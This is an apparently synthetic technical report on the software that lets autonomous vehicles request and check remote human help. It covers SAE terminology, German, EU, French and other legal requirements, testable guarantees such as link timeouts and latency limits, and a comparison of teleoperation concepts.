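# On-board software for remote monitoring and intervention in autonomous vehicles

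## What the on-board agent does and the terms it is described in

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks employ people to help the vehicles remotely. When a vehicle's software cannot resolve a scene, the vehicle contacts an operations centre, where a person looks through its cameras and sends back an answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven companies in the United States, found that all seven rely on remote staff in this way. The on-board agent is the software that handles the vehicle's side of this exchange. It reports the vehicle's condition, sends requests for help, receives the replies and checks them before the vehicle acts on them. It runs beside or inside the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task.

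How well the arrangement works depends on the agent as well as the remote staff. If the agent asks for help too late, sends a poor view of the scene or accepts an outdated answer, even competent staff may be unable to make up for it.

### One road closure, step by step

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written for the driverless-truck developer Aurora, gives an "unusual road closure" as a case where human judgement helps. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a similar case for a robotaxi, in which cones stand in an atypical pattern and the vehicle needs to confirm which lane they close.

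The robotaxi stops, and the agent sends a request, a message to get information, approval or a plan from a remote operator. Motional, another robotaxi developer, said in its letter to Senator Markey that its vehicles send a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the operator can approve or replace with a different path.

A remote operator is anyone away from the vehicle who monitors, assists or drives it. Zoox calls its remote operators "tacticians". Waymo calls its remote staff "agents", but in this report the on-board agent is a program. Waymo's staff see live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the vehicle perceives, and they can rewind the video to see how the scene arose. In this case the operator sees that the cones close the left lane and sends that answer.

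The remote operator's answer is called an instruction, a term that covers any message from the operator meant to change what the vehicle believes, plans or does. Even a statement of fact such as "The left lane is closed" is an instruction, because it changes where the vehicle goes next, just as a drawn path would.

Before the vehicle moves, the instruction must pass the acceptance check, which is the set of tests the on-board agent applies to it. Motional's vehicles evaluate their surroundings when they execute an instruction and do not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path. Waymo's letter to the senator cites a filmed case in which a vehicle delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the vehicle backed up to make room, then merged after the operator made another suggestion.

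The robotaxi then drives past the cones and the session ends. At Waymo, the exchange usually lasts a few seconds, and the operator then returns to a general pool to wait for the next vehicle.

Many episodes do not follow this sequence. Waymo's vehicles keep working on the problem while they wait and, according to the company's letter, settle "a vast majority" of requests before anyone answers. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. If Motional's staff cannot solve the problem remotely, the vehicle stays where it is and the company may send a field crew. These are the companies' own accounts of how they designed their systems. None of the seven would tell the senator's office how often its remote staff step in.

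### The driving task and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, starts from the dynamic driving task. This task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing a destination or departure time.

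An ADS performs the whole of that task on a sustained basis, and J3016 uses the term only for Levels 3 to 5 of its scale. A Level 3 system may alert a human who is ready to take over. J3016 calls this alert a "request to intervene", which differs from the requests described above. A Level 4 system works only in limited conditions but must be able to end a trip by itself. A Level 5 system works without those limits. Today's robotaxis and driverless trucks are Level 4.

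Those limited conditions of road, weather, speed and traffic, for which engineers designed the system, make up its operational design domain (ODD). One of J3016's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and only on prescribed roads. That truck is outside its ODD after dark or on a detour. Under J3016, a passing change, such as a sudden shower or a stretch of obscured lane lines, does not always count as an exit from the ODD, and the ADS determines when a change is serious enough to end normal driving.

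When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle goes to a minimal risk condition, which J3016 describes as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The standard gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre that has a system failure, turns on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. Stopping in the vehicle's current path can also qualify. Parr, Harvey and colleagues observed in 2024 that stopping also gives a remote operator time to understand what has happened, which nobody could do in the first moments after a collision.

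The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the vehicle to this state. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) distinguish the manoeuvre from the condition in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, because a vehicle can reach a stable stop and still cause a rear-end crash on the way there. They do not count a stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle performs it without analysing its environment.

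Whether the road closure lies inside the ODD makes a large difference if the vehicle loses its connection to the operator. J3016's example of remote help places the construction site inside the ODD, while Brettin and colleagues place theirs outside it. Their vehicle reaches the site, calls an operator, drives through with help, and continues alone after the connection closes. The request and the answer could be identical in both cases. If the connection fails halfway through, however, the J3016 vehicle is still in conditions that its designers planned for, so it should be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The other vehicle may have no dependable way to do that, since the operator can no longer reach it and the ADS is beyond its design limits.

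### Assistance, driving and monitoring

J3016 describes two kinds of remote help. In remote assistance, a remotely located human gives a driverless vehicle "information or advice" so that it can continue its trip "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage". The ADS performs the complete driving task throughout. In one example, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

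Remote driving is "real-time performance of part or all of the DDT and/or DDT fallback" by a remote driver. The DDT is the dynamic driving task, and DDT fallback is the response to a system failure or to leaving the operational design domain (ODD). A remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated driving system (ADS) on steering and speed.

Remote monitoring means observing data sent by the vehicle without influencing its motion. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) treat it as part of the other two activities rather than a third kind, because they hold that people can monitor effectively only if they know what they are looking for. BSI (2023), the British national standards body, counts watching the road as remote driving if the purpose is immediate, safety-critical intervention. Company practice also varies. Waymo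 says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle, while Zoox told the senator that its tacticians monitor the fleet but intervene only on request.

Authors also sometimes use the same terms differently. Parr and colleagues use "remote assistance" for helping passengers, emergency services or recovery crews, and "remote management" for guiding a stuck vehicle. A statement that a company offers "only remote assistance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the company is using. Most American companies use the term as J3016 defines it.

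Engineers had worked out the exchange before these terms were settled. *System and Method for Remotely Assisting Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Rust, Vogt and colleagues, 2017), a patent application by the robotaxi developer Cruise that goes back to provisional filings of early 2016, already described the full sequence: the onboard computer identifies a scenario where it needs assistance, transmits a request, receives a response and modifies the vehicle's operation. The application did not clearly separate assistance from driving. If the only way past a double-parked vehicle was across a double yellow line, the remote expert could draw a new route or take control. J3016, first published in 2014, gained its definitions of remote assistance and remote driving in the revision of April 2021, and SAE (2021) counted them among the more important changes. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium,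 an industry group affiliated with SAE, built on them in a best practice published in November 2023. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as "guidance, suggestions, or recommendations" without direct control of the vehicle, and calls the conditions that lead to a request "triggers". Aurora says that it led the work on these definitions, so they come from the companies whose operations they describe. A companion document published in August 2026, AVSC (2026), covers the training and human factors of remote staff.

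### Sense, plan and act

J3016 separates remote assistance from remote driving by who performs the driving task, which an outsider cannot always see. Shi and colleagues instead look at where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software.

An automated driving system (ADS) can be divided into three stages. In the sense stage, a perception module uses data from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and other sensors to locate the vehicle and identify the objects around it. A prediction module then estimates where those objects will go. In the plan stage, a behaviour module chooses an action such as waiting or overtaking, a path module plots a collision-free line for that action, and a trajectory module sets the speed along the line. In the act stage, a control module directs the actuators for the steering, throttle and brakes so that the vehicle follows the trajectory.

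Alongside these stages, the vehicle has remote operation modules, the hardware and software that connect the ADS to the control centre. They might add extra cameras, stitch several views into one and encode the video to send to the control centre over the network. They also decode the operator's input and convert it into a form the ADS can process. They may include a controller that blocks steering input that would lead to a collision.

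The vehicle also has functions that safeguard remote operation, which Shi and colleagues call its safety concept. These functions can keep the vehicle within its ODD, lower its maximum speed when objects are close, monitor its diagnostics, and bring it to a safe and comfortable stop if the connection drops. The functions a vehicle needs depend on the kind of remote help it receives.

Under their rule, the operator is assisting if the vehicle processes the operator's input only at the sense or plan stage, and driving if the input enters at the act stage, on the controller or the actuators. The amount of information the operator sends does not affect this classification.

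By this rule, all three kinds of answer that Waymo describes are assistance. Marking a lane as closed corrects the sense stage, while asking for a particular lane or proposing a path feeds the plan stage. Tesla's letter to the senator describes something else. As a last resort its operators may take direct control of a vehicle, at no more than 10 mph, and that is an act-stage input. (Whether some assistance amounts to driving under another name is a matter of dispute.)

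Shi and colleagues test the rule on an operator who sits at a steering wheel and pedals. The vehicle has detected something ahead that it cannot interpret, perhaps a shadow wrongly classified as an obstacle, and the only question is whether the vehicle can drive over it. The operator holds the wheel straight or steers as if to go around. The vehicle's remote operation modules treat this input as the operator's opinion about the object and do not use it to steer. The operator has therefore given assistance, despite using driving controls. A service's classification depends on what the on-board agent does with the operator's signal, so observing the control room is not enough to classify it.

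The rule can also be used to classify legal roles. Since 2021, German law has provided for a "technical supervisor" of Level 4 vehicles, who may approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or suggest another. The vehicle must still verify the manoeuvre and refuse it if it might endanger someone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the supervisor is a remote assistant, whose input may go only to the sense and plan stages. A separate German ordinance, limited to five years, has covered remote driving since December 2025.

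The rule does not address how much harm a wrong answer from the operator can do. Shi and colleagues give the example of an operator who tells the vehicle that an area is drivable, although the vehicle has detected an object there. This counts as assistance because it is a sense-stage input, yet it may lead the ADS to ignore the object and so weaken its collision avoidance. They hold that the operator must keep monitoring whenever such help takes the vehicle outside its ODD. "Assistance" in their sense means that the ADS is doing the driving, but in this example the ADS depends on the operator's answer for a correct picture of the road.

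### The parts of the loop and the agent's share

Remote help passes through a loop of four parts: the vehicle, the wireless network, the operator's workplace and the operator. The vehicle sends compressed sensor data to the workplace, which decodes and displays it. The operator looks at the display, decides what to do and responds with a mouse, a button or a wheel. The workplace may then rework that input, for instance by joining a few clicked points into a path, before sending it back for the vehicle to decode. Each of these conversions can introduce an error even when the operator's judgement is sound.

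The loop also takes time. Latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival, one-way unless stated otherwise. Waymo gives a median of about 150 milliseconds between its vehicles and its American centres and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. A person then needs much longer to read the scene and answer. Engineers check that the loop is still working with a heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals. If it stops arriving, the link or the sender has failed, but the missing message does not show which.

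In the terms of Shi and colleagues, the on-board agent consists of the software in the remote operation modules and those parts of the safety concept that deal with the link and the operator's input. In the road closure it had the following work:

- choosing and encoding the data that the operator saw
- composing the request, once the ADS had failed to resolve the cones
- decoding the answer and running the acceptance check
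- passing the accepted answer to the right stage of the ADS
- watching latency and heartbeat throughout, ready to call for a minimal risk manoeuvre
- recording the session.

The ADS still recognised the cones, planned the way past them and turned the wheels. Some tasks can be assigned to different parts of the system. J3016 has either a user or the ADS bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, whereas Brettin and colleagues also allow a dedicated subsystem to do it, which could still work in places where the ADS cannot. A server normally matches requests to free operators, because a single vehicle cannot determine which operators are available. Waymo, for example, has about 70 people on duty for some 3,000 vehicles. However, the Cruise application allowed for an "assistance router" as part of the onboard computer.

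## Writing down what the vehicle must guarantee

The agent can fail at any of its tasks, so engineers write down what the vehicle must guarantee before they build the software. The law requires some of these guarantees.

An engineer can test a requirement if it gives a trigger, a response and a limit. "If the link fails, the vehicle stops" has a trigger and a response but no limit. To be testable, it must also state how many seconds without a signal count as a failure, and how much time or distance the vehicle has to stop. German law sets several such numbers for remote driving but hardly any for remote assistance, which most robotaxi companies say they use.

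### Ten requirements in the German Road Traffic Act

A 2021 amendment added rules for Level 4 vehicles to the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), Germany's Road Traffic Act. The slides of the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) list "No driver" and "No remote driving" among the amendment's starting points. The technical supervisor can approve manoeuvres and switch the driving function off, but the vehicle does all the steering. Section 1e(2) lists ten things that the vehicle's equipment must be able to do. The wording used here is from the Act as amended in November 2023. The Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), passed in March, amends the Act again, so a manufacturer should check section 1e before building to it.

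Under number 1, the vehicle must handle the driving task in its approved operating area without a driver's intervention or permanent monitoring by the supervisor. This limits the design of the agent, because a vehicle that is safe only while someone watches its video does not qualify. Under number 2, the vehicle must obey the traffic rules and have a collision-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

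Under number 3, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a parked van, must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Under number 4, it must then propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and supply the data needed to judge them. Section 1f obliges the supervisor to enable a proposed manoeuvre, but only if the data allow an assessment and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. If the agent sends a blurred or incomplete view, the supervisor has no duty to release the vehicle, and it stays stopped.

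Number 5 requires the vehicle to check the supervisor's manoeuvres and refuse any that would endanger road users or bystanders. If it refuses one, it must go to a minimal risk condition instead. The Act does not set a probability of harm or minimum distance at which the vehicle must refuse, so the engineer chooses the threshold. A very cautious threshold blocks useful instructions and leaves vehicles standing in the road, while a lax one lets the vehicle carry out the supervisor's mistakes.

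Number 6 requires the vehicle to report any impairment of its equipment to the supervisor *unverzüglich*, which German lawyers read as "without culpable delay". A court can apply that standard after an accident, but it gives engineers no specific time limit to implement. Number 7 requires the vehicle to recognise its own limits and to enter a minimal risk condition when it reaches one of them, when a technical fault impairs the driving function, or when it reaches the edge of its operating area.

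Number 8 requires that the supervisor or the passengers be able to deactivate the driving function at any time, and that the vehicle then put itself into a minimal risk condition. The Act defines this as a standstill at the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, so deactivation means ending the trip safely, not braking at once. Number 8 has no exception for danger like the one in number 5, so on this wording the vehicle may refuse a manoeuvre but must obey an order to stop, although it still chooses where.

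Number 9 requires the vehicle to signal perceptibly to the supervisor when it needs approval for an alternative manoeuvre and when it needs to be deactivated. The deactivation signal must come with "sufficient" time in reserve, and the supervisor must then deactivate the vehicle without delay. The vehicle must also signal its own functional status.

Number 10 requires sufficiently stable radio links, protected against unauthorised interference. If the link to the supervisor breaks, or someone gains unauthorised access to it, the vehicle must go to a minimal risk condition, even if it needs no help at that moment. The Act sets no minimum duration for a break. Under a literal reading, losing the signal for half a second under a bridge could end the trip, so every manufacturer needs to choose a timeout and justify it.

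Section 1e(3) adds a concession for situations, other than a conflict with traffic law, that the vehicle cannot handle alone. The road closure with the unusual cones would probably fall under it. The vehicle still satisfies numbers 1 to 4 if the supervisor can specify an alternative manoeuvre, and the vehicle carries it out by itself and can prompt the supervisor with enough time in reserve. Again the Act does not say how much time is enough. That depends on how long a person takes to understand the scene, which the vehicle cannot determine from its own sensors.

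Section 1g covers records. The vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs it, must store 13 kinds of data, and the manufacturer must equip the vehicle to make this possible. The data include:

- the number and times of approved alternative manoeuvres
- network measurements such as latency and available bandwidth
- the software version and system-monitoring data
- commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside.

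The keeper must save these data whenever the supervisor intervenes, and after crashes, near misses, unplanned lane changes and disruptions to operation. An investigator can then compare what the supervisor ordered with the state of the link at the time.

### The Level 4 ordinance

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022) turns the Act into conditions for approval. It took effect on 1 July 2022 and was last amended by a law of 12 May 2026. A manufacturer must declare that its vehicle meets the functional requirements in Annex 1, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) checks that it does.

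Annex 1 repeats the refusal rule and adds that the driving function must validate any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. The driving function still decides whether to execute the manoeuvre, based on the current traffic at the scene. This matters because the supervisor always sees the scene with a slight delay. A pedestrian may step into the path after the supervisor has approved the manoeuvre, and only the vehicle can detect that in time.

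Under the AFGBV, a vehicle without conventional driving controls may leave a minimal risk condition only when the supervisor initiates it. The supervisor must first investigate why the vehicle stopped and whether the stop was necessary, and document the result. If a defect caused the stop, a person must drive the vehicle manually until the defect is repaired. That person may drive it by remote control from outside, but only at walking pace and from no more than six metres away. If the stationary vehicle endangers traffic, the company must have it removed from the road immediately, and the investigation can follow later using the recorded data.

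The vehicle must also monitor its own equipment continuously. If an impairment affects safe participation in traffic, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition. Vehicles without conventional controls must also report the impairment to the supervisor without delay. A vehicle with conventional controls must prevent anyone from reactivating the autonomous function while the impairment lasts.

The ordinance sets exact limits for some ordinary driving situations. If another car cuts in and the gap is closing at 50 km/h, for example, a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is above 1.41 seconds. Annex 1 sets no such limits for the supervisor's link, neither a maximum time for a fault report nor a length of silence after which the vehicle must stop.

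The manufacturer must supply those values in its own safety concept. The ordinance requires at least a simulated test of every relevant requirement and every dangerous scenario the manufacturer has identified, with at least three sets of parameters for the dangerous scenarios. Testers may introduce artificial faults and take the vehicle outside its intended operating area. A regulator can therefore judge whether a vehicle reacts to a lost link as its manufacturer promised, but has no common figure for comparing manufacturers.

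The link also affects where the vehicle may operate. To get an operating area approved, the keeper must show that the vehicle can be deactivated and its manoeuvres approved there at all times. If that is no longer assured, the authority must withdraw its approval of the area. A stretch of road with poor mobile coverage can therefore be unsuitable even if the vehicle could drive it without difficulty.

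### Remote driving and the limit of 0.2 seconds

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), or StVFernLV, governs remote driving from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030. The remote driver is legally the driver and may drive only one vehicle at a time. Because the vehicle depends on the remote driver from moment to moment, the ordinance limits the delay.

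It defines two latencies. The video latency runs from the moment a camera captures an image until the image is complete on the remote driver's screen. The command latency runs from the output of a control at the workstation to the arrival of the command at the vehicle's actuators. Unless the company takes extra measures, the two together must satisfy

t_video + t_command ≤ 0.2 seconds.

Sound from around the vehicle must arrive no later than the video. Warnings that directly support driving, such as a brake warning, have a separate limit of 0.2 seconds. These limits do not include the remote driver's reaction time.

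If the sum rises above 0.2 seconds, the system must alert the remote driver and display a lower permitted speed. The ordinance calculates this speed from the distance that the vehicle covers during the delay, which must be no longer than it would have been at 0.2 seconds. For a speed v and a total latency t, the new speed is

v_new = v × 0.2 / t.

At 50 km/h the vehicle covers 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the latency rises to 0.25 seconds, the vehicle has to slow to 40 km/h to cover the same distance in that time. If the latency is still too high at 40 km/h, the system repeats the calculation from the new speed, which gives 32 km/h and then about 26 km/h. A connection that stays slightly too slow therefore slows the vehicle step by step towards a standstill. Even with a good connection, the vehicle must not exceed 80 km/h.

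The ordinance also specifies what the vehicle must do without its driver. It must detect by itself that it has lost a necessary data link, that a system relevant to driving has failed, or that it has reached the edge of its operating area. In the first two cases it must reach a minimal risk condition without endangering others. The software for this may have a lower degree of automation than the Act requires of highly automated vehicles, so a remotely driven van needs some automatic driving ability but not a full ADS. The vehicle also needs a separate emergency braking system. After such a stop, remote driving may resume only when someone has found and fixed the cause.

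Both the passengers and the remote driver must have an emergency stop switch that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The vehicle must also stop if the workstation no longer detects the remote driver in the seat, or if the remote driver is inattentive and does not respond to a warning. In the last two cases, the on-board agent has to act on a report about the remote driver, whereas the Level 4 rules concentrate on reports about the vehicle.

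Before a session starts, the remote driver must log in with a personal key, and the vehicle and the workstation must authenticate each other with electronic certificates. The vehicle must also have completed a self-diagnosis without safety-relevant errors. For crashes, near misses, lost links and minimal risk conditions, the vehicle must store data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after the event. It keeps each command in the format the workstation sent it in, and the company must pass the event data to the KBA without delay.

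The AFGBV, by comparison, specifies the times of approved manoeuvres in whole seconds. That is too coarse to show whether an approval arrived just before or just after a pedestrian moved. A developer of a Level 4 vehicle would benefit from recording at the finer resolution even where the AFGBV does not require it.

### The European Union and France

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for type approval of fully automated vehicles, meaning the official approval of a vehicle model. *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding methodological paper from the French Ministry for Transportation, summarises the regulation's rules on remote staff. The regulation allows a "remote intervention operator" to perform the tasks of an on-board operator from outside the vehicle if it is safe to do so. This person "shall not drive" the vehicle, and the ADS continues to perform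 the driving task.

Many of the requirements apply only if the manufacturer has made a remote operator part of its safety concept. The vehicle must then have an audiovisual means for occupants to call the operator, cameras that show the operator the passenger space and the surroundings, and a power-operated door that the operator can open remotely. German law requires a technical supervisor for every Level 4 vehicle, whereas the European regulation does not require a remote operator.

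If there is an operator, the vehicle must report major faults to the operator as soon as it detects them. It must also warn the operator when it reaches the boundary of its ODD and performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. The event recorder must store the ADS's requests and the operator's responses. The manufacturer must describe the conditions that trigger a request, but the ministry's summary gives no deadline for sending one.

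The regulation also requires the approval process to cover human error. Test scenarios must include an absent remote operator and an operator who overrides the ADS. The approval authority must assess the manufacturer's analysis of operator errors and misunderstandings, as well as loss of connectivity.

The European and German rules differ on restarting. Regulation 2022/1426 allows a vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition once the ADS's self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The German AFGBV requires the supervisor to investigate. If a short network failure stopped fifty vehicles, the European rule would allow them all to restart on their own checks, while the German rule would require a supervisor to investigate each stop. The German rule is safer if the self-checks are unreliable, but it can leave a queue of vehicles waiting for supervisors after a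 single network fault.

France's Decree 2021-873 defines what a remote operator may order. The operator may activate or deactivate the system, instruct it to perform, modify or interrupt a manoeuvre, and acknowledge manoeuvres that it proposes. The operator may also instruct the navigation system to choose or change a route or the passengers' stopping points. Ordinance 2021-443 reserves these powers for authorised people who hold a driving licence for the vehicle's category.

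The French Ministry for Transportation distinguishes an instruction from a "pure command". In the ministry's reading of the decree, the system takes the instruction into account, carries it out while keeping people safe, and remains responsible for the manoeuvre. The same holds for a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposed and the operator acknowledged. Even if the operator's instruction takes precedence over the system's own choice, the operator has not taken over the driving. This reading is close to the German refusal rule, but the German rule is binding law and explicitly forbids the vehicle from executing a dangerous manoeuvre.

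### California, the United Kingdom and Japan

California's Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in 2024, added duties that apply from July 2026. A driverless vehicle must carry a two-way voice device that lets nearby emergency responders speak to a remote human operator. Emergency officials may also send the company an "emergency geofencing message" marking an area that vehicles should leave or avoid, and the company must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes of receiving it. This is one of the few measurable limits on responding to an outside order. As worded, it covers only the company's direction to the fleet, so it sets no deadline for the vehicles to clear the area.

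The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. This resembles number 1 of the German list. The Act leaves the detailed technical requirements to regulations.

Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless Level 4 services with a permit since April 2023. If the responsible supervisor is not on board, the operating company must provide equipment that conveys the state of the vehicle and its surroundings in pictures and sound. The supervisor must end the automated trip if this equipment stops working properly. The supervisor can do that remotely only while some link to the vehicle still works, so the vehicle also needs its own response to a lost connection.

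### Turning the texts into tests

For a lost link, the trigger might be that the agent has received no valid heartbeat for T seconds. The vehicle then begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, stops and turns on its hazard lights. ISO 23793-1, a standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, can help the engineer specify this response, but the engineer still has to justify T. At 50 km/h a vehicle covers about 14 metres per second, so with a two-second timeout it travels about 28 metres before the manoeuvre begins. A shorter timeout reduces this distance but causes more unnecessary stops. The test should therefore measure both the reaction to a dead link and the number of stops caused by short, harmless gaps.

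The other guarantees need separate tests. To test refusal, an engineer can move a dummy pedestrian into the path after the supervisor has approved it. To test the stop order, the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle during an approved manoeuvre. To test truthful reporting, the engineer can introduce a known fault, such as a blocked camera, and compare it with what the supervisor's screen shows. The German texts require prompt fault reports but don't set a permitted rate of missed or false reports.

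The table lists each guarantee with the main texts it is based on. Where the table gives no threshold, the manufacturer has to choose one and justify it.

| Guarantee | Main texts that require it | Measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully | Road Traffic Act, s. 1e(2) nos. 6 and 9; AFGBV, Annex 1 no. 5; StVFernLV, Annex 1; EU 2022/1426 | Level 4: none, only "without delay". Remote driving: 0.2 seconds for warnings that directly support the driving |
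| Ask in time | Road Traffic Act, s. 1e(2) no. 9 and s. 1e(3) | None, only "sufficient" time in reserve |
| Refuse unsafe instructions | Road Traffic Act, s. 1e(2) no. 5; AFGBV, Annex 1 no. 14.1 | None for the probability of harm or the distance to a person |
| Stop safely without a link | Road Traffic Act, s. 1e(2) no. 10; StVFernLV, Annex 1 nos. 3.3 and 3.11 | None for the length of silence or the time taken to stop |
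| Obey a stop order | Road Traffic Act, s. 1e(2) no. 8; StVFernLV, Annex 1 nos. 3.6 and 3.7; California AB 1777 for orders to leave an area | Germany: none for the time taken to stop. California: two minutes for the company to direct its fleet |
| Authenticate | Road Traffic Act, s. 1e(2) no. 10; AFGBV, Annex 1 nos. 6 and 16; StVFernLV, Annex 1 nos. 3.11 and 4.1 | No number. Remote driving: a personal key for the driver and certificates on both sides, which a tester can check as present or absent |
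| Record | Road Traffic Act, s. 1g; AFGBV, Annexes 1 and 2; StVFernLV, Annex 3; EU 2022/1426 | Level 4 in Germany: times of approved manoeuvres in whole seconds. Remote driving: ten seconds before and after an event |

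## Choosing which remote instructions the vehicle will accept

Engineers have to decide which kinds of instruction the vehicle will accept before they can write software to check them. German law excludes remote driving from ordinary Level 4 service, but it leaves open how a supervisor specifies a manoeuvre. American companies have made different choices. Accepting more kinds of instruction lets remote operators free more stuck vehicles, but it also lets a mistaken operator do more harm.

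### From an answer to a steering command

Researchers call ways of helping a vehicle remotely "teleoperation concepts". *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann et al., 2022) sorts published concepts into six groups by which parts of the sense, plan and act stages the operator replaces or influences. Together with plain answers and stop orders, these groups range from giving the operator little authority to giving the operator full control.

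The instruction with the least authority is an answer to a question from the vehicle. Waymo's staff, for instance, report whether a cabin is clean or occupied and which lane a row of cones closes. An answer about the road enters at the sense or plan stage, and the vehicle still plans its own path and watches for collisions. A slow network only delays the answer, which is harmless unless the scene changes before it arrives. This method works for problems the designers foresaw well enough to write a question about.

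The operator has slightly more authority when approving a plan that the vehicle proposes. In the version that Majstorović and colleagues call interactive path planning, the software computes many possible paths, groups similar ones and offers the operator the best of each group. The vehicle takes the operator's choice as its plan, then smooths the path, keeps it clear of obstacles and follows it. The vehicle can check every option because it generated them all, and the operator's choice is a single short message that can be sent over a poor connection. This method only helps if the vehicle can find a usable path.

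Sometimes the vehicle finds no path because its own limits forbid one. Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, let the operator change those limits. One of them is

θ_k ≤ θ_stop,

where θ_k is the vehicle's progress along its path at step k of the plan, and θ_stop is the farthest point it may reach. In a simulation, a vehicle treated a smoking manhole cover as an obstacle, stood still for 25 seconds and then requested help. The operator sent a new θ_stop beyond the smoke 26 seconds later. The vehicle proposed a trajectory, the operator approved it after 4 seconds, and 17 seconds after that the operator handed control back. In a second simulation a concrete barrier blocked the lane, and the operator added the road's shoulder to the area where the vehicle could drive.

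In the manhole case, the approved trajectory ran through something the vehicle still perceived as an obstacle, so the vehicle could no longer rely on its perception of that object to stay safe. Le Large and colleagues therefore require the operator to watch the whole manoeuvre and be ready to stop it.

An operator can also correct the vehicle's perception directly by drawing a polygon around an object and marking the area as free space or as an obstacle. This instruction enters at the sense stage and contains no path or speed, so the vehicle can still check everything except the operator's correction. It also places few demands on the network. It suits false detections, which are common. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, cite an analysis of 2,629 disengagements, occasions when the ADS switched off, in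 California's reports for 2021. Object detection was the most common cause, with 708, followed by path planning, with 669. Brecht and colleagues leave open how long a correction should stay valid, which matters for safety because a person could later walk into an area marked as free.

In waypoint guidance, the operator clicks points on a map or camera image and the software joins them into a path. The vehicle sets the speed and may deviate from the path to avoid obstacles. The operator can guide the vehicle through a scene for which it has no proposal of its own. The waypoints enter the software at the planning stage, and the method tolerates latency well, but the vehicle may stop repeatedly to wait for more points.

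In trajectory guidance, the operator sets the speed as well as the path, and the vehicle only has to follow them. This can work even when the vehicle's perception has failed, but then nothing on board checks for obstacles. The operator also has to keep supplying new segments, which Majstorović, Hoffmann and Diermeyer's *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) describes as a significant drawback. In one early design, each segment was a few metres long, and the vehicle stopped at the end of it unless the operator had added another.

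Orders to stop or resume can override the vehicle's own decision about whether to move, even though they look simpler than a drawn path. A stop order can trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle still chooses where to stop. The order is one short message, but it becomes less useful with every second of delay, so it cannot replace the vehicle's own collision avoidance. An order to resume can be more dangerous because it lets a vehicle that is waiting for permission move. After a collision, it may depend on the operator's judgement that nobody is trapped under the vehicle, which the sensors may be unable to confirm.

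At the top of the range, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes. In direct control, these commands go to the actuators, and the concept itself includes no check on them. In shared control, the operator uses the same wheel and pedals, but an on-board controller checks each command against the obstacles it detects and overrides commands that would cause a collision. Both concepts need a fast, stable and uninterrupted connection. They can solve almost any problem that leaves the vehicle able to move, although shared control also needs the vehicle's perception system to be working.

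### What the comparisons found

Brecht and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich asked eight experts from research and industry to compare the six concepts. The experts watched simulated videos of five situations and rated each concept from one to five on several measures, including a new measure of the risk from operator mistakes. They also ranked the concepts for each situation. The table gives some of these ranks, with 1 as the best. "Collaborative planning" is the researchers' name for having the vehicle and operator agree on a path.

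| Concept | Low risk from operator error | Robustness to network problems | False obstacle | Unmapped construction site | Left turn through traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception modification | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Collaborative planning | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Waypoint guidance | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Trajectory guidance | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shared control | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct control | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

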